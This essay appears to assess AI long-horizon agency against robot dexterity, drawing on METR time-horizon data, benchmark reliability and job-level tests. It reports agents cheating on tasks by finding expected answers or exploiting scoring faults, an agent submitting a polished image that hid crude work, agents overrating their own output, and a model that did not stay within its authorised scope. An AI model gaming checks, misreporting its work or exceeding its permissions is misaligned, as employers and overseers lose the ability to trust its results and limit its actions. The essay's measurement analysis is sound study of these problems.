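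chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

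### The series and its doubling times

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives METR's rounded 50% horizons for GPT-4, o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For three other models, both the 50% and 80% horizons are available from the same round of testing. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a forum user, tdo, quotes both for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both for Claude Opus 4.5. The last row gives METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. I calculated the ratios.

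| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At most 0.19 |

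The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. For example, Lee gives about three hours for GPT-5 instead of 2 hours 17 minutes.

Forecasters use at least three doubling times, each from different data. The seven-month figure comes from the original suite of 170 tasks and the best models released between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated 212 days for the 50% horizon, give or take 40, and 213 days for the 80% horizon. The four-month figure began as a possible speed-up within the same data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the trend as doubling every seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". It therefore rested on only a year or so of models. (Some later press reports, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*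 (2026), give four months as the pace in the original chart.)

The 89-day figure comes from the enlarged suite of 228 tasks and covers models released since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier models on this suite and left out the rest, for instance because they were no longer public or had been far from the best when they came out. The estimate also predates METR's March correction to its curve fitting.

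METR published its latest measurement on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For this measurement, METR added much longer tasks to its test suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article in the technology news site The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

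The speed-up is probably real, though its size is uncertain. On Lee's figures, the 50% horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling every 6.3 months. It then grew eighteenfold in the 14 months to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 5.3 hours would mean a doubling every 4.7 months since o1. These calculations are mine, and they ignore the uncertainty in o1's horizon.

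AI's earlier progress may also have been on an easier part of the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain between GPT-4 and o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the faster growth since then is more impressive because it was on the harder part of the scale.

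### From sixteen hours to a working year

A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, it takes about 9.3 doublings. I extrapolated the dates in the table from May 2026, when METR published the Mythos Preview figures.

| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
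|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 20 months (January 2028) | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 27 months (August 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

The November reading gives a similar result. If the reported work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, reaching 2,000 hours would take 5.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take about 20 months, until July 2028.

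Each of these dates depends on several assumptions, and a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that AI can do a year of anyone's job. Taken at face value, the dates suggest that physical dexterity will hold back full automation longer than long-horizon agency will. The latest date is several years before 2036, and Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones after that.

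The first row is based on a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that this bar does not address reliable performance, and most employers would probably agree. The 80% row is better, but one year-long project in five would still fail. That row also depends on the 80% horizon continuing to double as fast as the 50% horizon, as it did in the original data.

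Both rows assume a constant doubling time. METR defends this assumption on the grounds that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or an even faster hyperbolic curve, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown since. The pace could still change in either direction. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with the research. If that help keeps growing, the doubling time could shrink further. However, METR called the estimate very uncertain, and before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most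 useful. METR also saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

Treating a year of work as one 2,000-hour task may overstate the time horizon an AI needs for some jobs. A bookkeeper's year contains hundreds of tasks that hardly depend on one another, and a system with a horizon of a few days might manage nearly all of them. Replacing a hospital's appointment system, by contrast, is one task that lasts for months.

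METR also measures a task's length by how long it would take a newcomer. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would need less time. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. If that applied to every task, a year of an insider's work would correspond to 20,000 of METR's hours. The tenfold difference would add 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if task length doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

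### What a constant failure rate would imply

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Ord's 2025 paper gives a way to estimate it. He asked why a system that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one, since sixteen hours of work looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row.

He suggests that the system might have the same chance of failing during every minute of human work. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. A system with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

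This model gives the horizon at any success rate. If a system has an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so its 80% horizon should be roughly a third of its 50% horizon. The exact ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322. For 99% success, the ratio is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.0145, so a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

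The 99% horizon needs about 13 doublings to grow from 14 minutes to 2,000 hours. By my calculation, that takes 52 months at the four-month pace and 92 months at the seven-month pace, so it would reach 2,000 hours in September 2030 or around the end of 2033. Requiring 99% success therefore adds two to four years to the dates for 50% success. This weakens the case that agency will be solved long before dexterity, though on these assumptions it doesn't reverse the order.

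Ord explains a constant failure rate by suggesting that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. This would suggest that AI agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes, which is a large part of long-horizon agency. The people METR tested seemed to do better. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord noted that this difference could be an illusion, because the people varied in skill and the best of them could have accounted for most of the successes on longer tasks.

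The half-life model overestimates the 80% horizon of every AI model in the table that has one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only one available when Ord wrote, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25 against a predicted 0.32, which he considered within the margin of error. The ratios since then have been 0.18, 0.09 and at most 0.19. A half-life of 16 hours would give Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of more than five hours, but METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes.

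Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how later researchers tried to explain the gap. Fergus Hamilton fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task. Their shape parameter is 1 when the rate is constant and below 1 when the rate falls. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that failure rates probably decline during a task.

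For the same 50% horizon, a system whose failure rate declines during a task will succeed more often on long tasks, but less often on short ones, than a system with a constant failure rate. Suppose the shape parameter is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours. The system would succeed on about 6% of 160-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. But its 99% horizon would be about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes, because more of its failures come early. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons, puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. These three estimates of the 99% horizon are my calculations, and their spread shows how little anyone knows about reliability at that level.

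Zhao argues that the time-horizon curve can't show whether the failure rate declines within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. About 27% of attempts fail in the first hour, most of them on the hard tasks. Few attempts at hard tasks are left by the fifth hour, and only about 7% of the remaining attempts fail in that hour. The overall failure rate has dropped even though the rate within each task stayed constant.

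Tasks of the same length clearly differ in how hard they are for AI. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each task near its horizon, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. In METR's data, all six attempts had the same result on about two-thirds of those tasks.

Zhao therefore compares repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. Succeeding twice is less likely than succeeding at the longer task if the rate falls as the task goes on, and more likely if it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any of the models. The results suggested a rising rate for the five best models in METR's older data.

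The finding is fragile. In the newer data, none of the ten best models showed a clearly rising rate once Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. Even a clear rise could mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than human time suggests, while the failure rate during any single task stays constant. Testing this would require the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. Ord's model is still useful for rough estimates, but it isn't a reliable explanation of why agents fail.

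The repeated runs show that an agent's failures are less random than the half-life model implies. If agents failed at the same constant rate on every task, requiring four successes out of four would cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.4. Agents tend to succeed repeatedly at some tasks and fail repeatedly at others. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks an agent would reliably complete could hand those over without checking everything. Otherwise, a person still has to check all the work, and agency still limits automation even when most of the work is right.

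### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, which is why Mythos Preview's figure is only a lower bound. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. To locate a system's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to show where its ability ended. The interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month pace. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

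The measurements are noisy, but they still reflect some progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She has since joined METR, and by early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR had guessed the human times more often for its longest tasks.

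Human completion times are still the weakest part of the measure. Faisal reports that they are mostly estimates in the enlarged November suite. This is because long tasks take so much work to time. Timing three people on each of 40 tasks that last a 160-hour month would take 19,200 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects that METR's human testers are a very small, biased sample drawn from its staff's peers.

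If the recorded time humans need for every task were twice the true time, every model's horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors in the times for only the longest tasks do distort the trend, because they change the newest models' horizons but not those of older models. If METR's experts overestimate how long a two-week task takes, part of the recent acceleration will be an artefact.

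Cheating can affect the measured horizon even more than noise. An agent may find the expected answer or exploit a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs automatically, and several people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026 it estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The lowest figure counts those runs as failures, and the highest counts them as successes. These two figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

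Excluding the runs with cheating can also skew the estimate, since a system may cheat most on the tasks it can't do honestly. The lowest figure is the most relevant to this dispute, because long-horizon agency includes judging what is permitted, and an employee who fakes the result hasn't done the job. That figure may still underestimate the model's technical skill, since the model may have cheated on some tasks it could have done properly.

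METR's main suite also leaves out most of the judgment that a long project requires, because a program must be able to score every task. In November METR added some tasks without automatic scoring. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal reports that the best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgment. Horizons also vary widely between fields, as METR found in 2025, and agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 35% success rate for agents on OpenAI's own research tasks of four to eight hours.

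## Whether benchmark results carry over to whole jobs

METR measures time horizons on tidy tasks that a program can score, and very little of the work of replacing a hospital's appointment system is like that. If AI does only somewhat worse on messier work, the dates in the previous section are a few years too early. If it does far worse, or stops improving at that work, those dates are a poor guide to when AI could take over long projects.

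### What a job adds to a task

The goal of a real project is often unclear. A manager who asks for a better booking system may want shorter phone calls or fewer missed appointments, and an agent can do excellent work on the wrong one. If an agent has a 70% chance of choosing the right goal and an 80% chance of achieving whichever goal it chooses, it satisfies the manager only 56% of the time. Goals can also change halfway through. Snorkel AI's results page, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, lists a best score of 28% on SlopCode Bench, a programming test whose requirements change as the work goes on.

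Employees also know things that nobody has written down, such as which clinic still takes bookings by fax. An agent without that knowledge will make a choice that seems sensible but is wrong. Even written evidence is hard to find when it is incomplete and scattered. Snorkel AI reports a best score of 30.5% on a test of insurance decisions made under those conditions.

Working with other people adds delays and misunderstandings. An agent may have to wait for an answer, notice that it is evasive, and go back to someone who has changed their mind. Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that its tasks involve no interaction with other agents.

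A job also lasts long enough for people to learn from it. A clerk who books a patient into a closed clinic in March is unlikely to do it again in June. An agent that starts each task afresh is as likely to make the error in June as in March, unless it keeps good notes and consults them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that most benchmarks score each task independently, so they can't show whether an agent did the second task better because it had done the first.

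Without an automatic grader, an agent has trouble telling whether it has finished. It may stop too early, or spend hours improving something already good enough. AI developers also have less feedback to train it with, and Narayanan suspects this shortage is holding AI back.

Finally, employees have limits on what they may do, and one bad action can outweigh many good ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside its own workspace, but those two mattered more than all the rest. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

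*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* combined 16 such complications into a "messiness" score. They included mistakes that can't be undone, resources that each attempt uses up, and results that are hard to measure. Messiness lowered AI's success more than people's. But AI improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on neat ones, which suggests jobs might lag behind benchmarks by a roughly constant factor.

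### Horizons outside software

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons for other kinds of work from published scores on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best systems had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months.

For computer use, where an agent works with windows, buttons and web pages like an office worker, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, so METR put computer use about two years behind. My own calculation agrees, since a gap that size is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months each. Part of the trouble was clumsiness. More than 75% of the failures examined for one benchmark involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the agent had correctly described what it meant to do.

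Driving improved much more slowly. METR took drivers' reports of how far Tesla's software travelled before the drivers took over, and converted the distances into minutes. The resulting time horizon doubled about every 20 months. Drivers may have used the software only on roads they expected it to handle, and METR thought Waymo, the driverless taxi company, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

These numbers are rough. METR had no human completion times for many of the benchmarks, and for some it had only an overall score, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of these tests. The data included so few slow domains that METR couldn't tell whether those domains would catch up or stagnate.

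Computer use has since improved a lot. The original OSWorld tasks were simple, and people took a median of about 112 seconds to do them, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*. People succeeded about 73% of the time, and the best systems at the time a little over 40%. *OSWorld 2.0* replaced those tasks with 108 much longer ones, some of which take a skilled person more than two hours. The best system on Snorkel AI's list, Claude Opus 5, now completes 44% of them.

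That doesn't convert neatly into a time horizon, because many tasks that people finish quickly are still hard for agents. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still cites the gap of 40 to 100 times, but that figure shouldn't be taken as a current measurement.

### Code that passes its tests

Even in software, work that passes automated tests may not meet an employer's standards. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small test of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human developer's tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found that all of them needed further work before the projects could use them.

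Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, so the sample is very small. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent did most of the work but left some for a person to finish.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), drew on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. Even after the researchers adjusted for this strictness,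 the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

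The study also offers weak evidence that real usefulness grows more slowly than benchmark scores. The share of changes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. But the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

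Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this in its own sample and found it in only one of 27 problems. Still, a benchmark score can be too high or too low, and an employer would have to review some of the work to find out which.

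### Tests built from paid or realistic work

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the closest thing to a test on real digital jobs. Its 240 projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis, and freelancers had already completed most of them for clients (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half took 11.5 hours or less.

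The agent receives the client's written brief and the necessary files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

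By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1%. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. If all 240 projects counted toward these scores, the top two models are one project apart.

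Some of this increase comes from better conditions for the agents. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work. The critic helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. Most projects had a budget of $50, but Fable 5, which costs more to run, had $150. It is reasonable to give a worker these resources, but they make it hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the models.

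GDPval, a test from OpenAI, gives much higher scores. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare it with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment customer. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and in February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro's work matched or beat the professional's on 74% of the tasks.

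*APEX-Agents* (2026) covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the best score at launch was 24.0%. A newer test, Agents' Last Exam, covers 55 kinds of computer work, from designing circuit boards to calculating legal fees.

| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Who or what judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
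| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | An AI model with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 | Not given | A program, against hidden answers | 45.9% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours | People, against a professional's work | 21.25% (autumn 2026) |

Task length explains little of the difference in scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and one of the lowest scores. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish others that would take a person hours. A time horizon can't describe such results, because the measure depends on longer tasks being harder.

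The type of output matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in text or an office document, which language models produce well. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, because its creators needed projects that judges could inspect in a web browser. An agent must operate design software and notice when a ring looks badly made or an animation is out of sync with the voice. Brand and Burnham also report that Mercor revised the APEX tasks to make them harder for AI, and that agents must find what they need among irrelevant files.

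Scores also depend on the standard for success. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra earned 73.1% of the available marks but fully completed only 42.6% of the tasks, according to Snorkel AI. The software around the model can matter just as much. On MBABench 2.0, which requires agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, Astra scored 15.8% through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and half that through ChatGPT.

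Using AI judges instead of human ones can also inflate a score. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older AI models. The automatic judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people had given it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to see that.

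An AI could get a perfect score on any of these tests without being tested on much of what a job involves. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with other people, and Brand and Burnham note that in all three tests they reviewed, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores well to move office workers from doing tasks to delegating and checking them, but they don't expect high scores to show that AI can do whole jobs.

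The work also changes as AI improves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing website Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI creates work for people. But if the study is right, AI will be able to do a smaller share of this year's projects than of last year's.

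### Evidence from real projects in 2026

Outside benchmarks, one of the strongest cases for fast progress comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. AI agents rewrote its 535,496 lines for a different technical foundation in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or even read carefully. The agents must have kept a very large number of interdependent pieces consistent, which is a central part of long-horizon agency.

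A port also suits AI unusually well. The old program defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to find out what the users want, and engineers can run both programs and compare the results. The case shows that AI can complete very large projects when the goal is already fixed and mistakes are easy to detect, but it is weaker evidence about the hospital's appointment system.

Anthropic's figures cover a wider range of work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This is impressive if the measure is sound, because research involves vague goals and slow feedback. But people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The figure shows a rapid change in who does most of the work, but not how often Claude would succeed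 without supervision.

OpenAI's results suggest that this supervision matters. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. If the 35% success rate mentioned earlier counts those tasks as successes, agents finished fewer than 18% of attempted tasks without help.

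Ramez Naam goes further in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat, with an 80% horizon still near 15 minutes. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own suite was about 12 times longer, though the two figures are for different companies' models. Naam's reading can be consistent with Anthropic's, because a company can hand over more and more work to AI while the AI's reliability on unsupervised tasks hardly changes, provided that engineers are good at catching the failures.

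In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the judgment that research requires. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two papers can't establish a failure rate, and the original authors may have judged the studies more harshly because they knew how they had answered the questions themselves. Still, the agents could do the engineering, which benchmarks mostly measure, but failed at deciding what would count as a good answer.

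Judgment also includes knowing what one is allowed to do. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. However good its work is, an employer can't leave such a system alone with patients' records or a company's bank account. Someone has to approve its actions or restrict what it can access.

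### How to discount a benchmark horizon

Readers can adjust a benchmark horizon in steps to apply it to a particular job. The numbers below are my own illustration and start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the work-week horizon reported in November 2026.

1. Check that longer tasks are harder for AI in this line of work. METR did not calculate a horizon if, for most models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 1.28 times. If length hardly matters, as in the Remote Labor Index, use the success rate on similar projects and ignore the remaining steps that involve time.

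2. Divide the job into the smallest pieces that one worker could hand to another without a long explanation. Then count the hours in each piece, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does when it weights tasks by their length. A job might consist of 95 short tasks and one long one, with the long one taking most of the year.

3. Choose the success rate that the employer needs. In METR's original data the odds of failure rose about 1.8 times with each doubling of length. At that rate, moving from 50% to 80% success shortens the horizon from 40 hours to about 8.

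4. Multiply the chance of passing an automatic test by the chance that a reviewer would accept the result. If reviewers accept 90% of passing work, the agent has to pass 89% of the time for 80% of its work to be usable, and the horizon falls to 3.6 hours. If they accept only half, as in METR's study of maintainers, no task is short enough to reach 80%. The agent would first have to improve its work in response to comments.

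5. Convert a newcomer's hours into an employee's. If an insider works three times as fast, 3.6 hours becomes 1.2 hours of that person's time. At the tenfold difference mentioned in the previous section, it becomes 22 minutes. Naam's 15 minutes is lower still, so for research these discounts may be too small.

6. Test work in graphical programs separately. Dividing by another 40 to 100 would leave a couple of minutes at most, which is hard to square with the latest computer-use scores.

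7. Count the actions that nobody can undo, because hours are the wrong unit for them. An agent that sends 20 messages a day and makes a serious mistake in one out of 1,000 would make five such mistakes in a 250-day working year. An employer may find that acceptable for appointment reminders and unacceptable for prescriptions.

Steps 3 to 5 shorten the horizon by a factor of 33 to 110, or 5.1 to 6.8 doublings. If that factor stays constant, it delays any given horizon by 20 to 27 months when horizons double every four months, and by 35 to 48 months when they double every seven. Adding this delay to the dates for a 2,000-hour horizon at 50% success gives a range of mid-2030 to mid-2034. The whole range is earlier than 2036, Brooks's date for robot hands.

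The answer then depends on whether the discount is constant. METR said in 2025 that it didn't know whether performance on real tasks lags behind benchmarks by a fixed factor or improves at a slower rate. Similar progress on messy and neat tasks suggests a fixed factor, and the rapid rise in the Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Naam's flat line suggests a slower rate, in which case the delay grows every year and agency could hold back full automation longer than dexterity.

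## How well robots handle objects today

The answer also depends on how quickly robots learn to handle objects, which is harder to track. Robotics has no widely accepted standard benchmarks, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), and companies mostly publish success rates on tasks they chose themselves. In 2026 those rates ranged from 40% for picking up toys in strangers' living rooms to 100% for one factory task, though picking up the toys was arguably harder.

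### How robots learn to handle objects

Most factory robots don't learn. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program the movement once, and the arm repeats it as long as every frame arrives in the same position.

Robots that must handle varied objects usually learn first from human demonstrations. These are recorded by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's arms from a distance while a computer stores the camera images and movements. Technicians at Physical Intelligence's San Francisco laboratory guide the arms with joysticks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robot, la nuova era domestica*.

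Engineers then use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the T-shirt" and outputs robot movements. They can build it on a language model that has already learned what a T-shirt is, so the recordings mainly have to teach movement. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines one of Google's open language models with a motion-generating network about a fifth its size, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

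People demonstrating a task mostly do it properly, so a robot that learns by copying them may have had little training in what to do after it drops a sleeve. The company Physical Intelligence tackles this by having people correct the robot while it works. The robot then practises alone using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to better results. TecnoAndroid reports that in Physical Intelligence's internal tests, this training more than doubled performance on tasks such as folding clothes, making coffee and assembling boxes.

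Developers have also cut the number of demonstrations they need by pretraining, which means training a model on broad data before teaching it any particular task. According to Figure's *Helix* in 2025, teaching a robot one new behaviour took hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. By early 2026, Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of data per task for most tasks in a hard set that included unlocking a door with a key. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

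### Five questions to ask of any robot result

A success rate means little unless the reader knows what the robot had to do and how much help it got. These five questions cover most of what a headline number can leave out.

1. Was the setting unfamiliar? A robot may have learned one particular kitchen instead of learning how kitchens work. In the simulated tests of *X2Real* (2026), the creators' own model succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those of its training and 34.3% in new ones.

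2. How varied were the objects? Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder clothes such as jeans.

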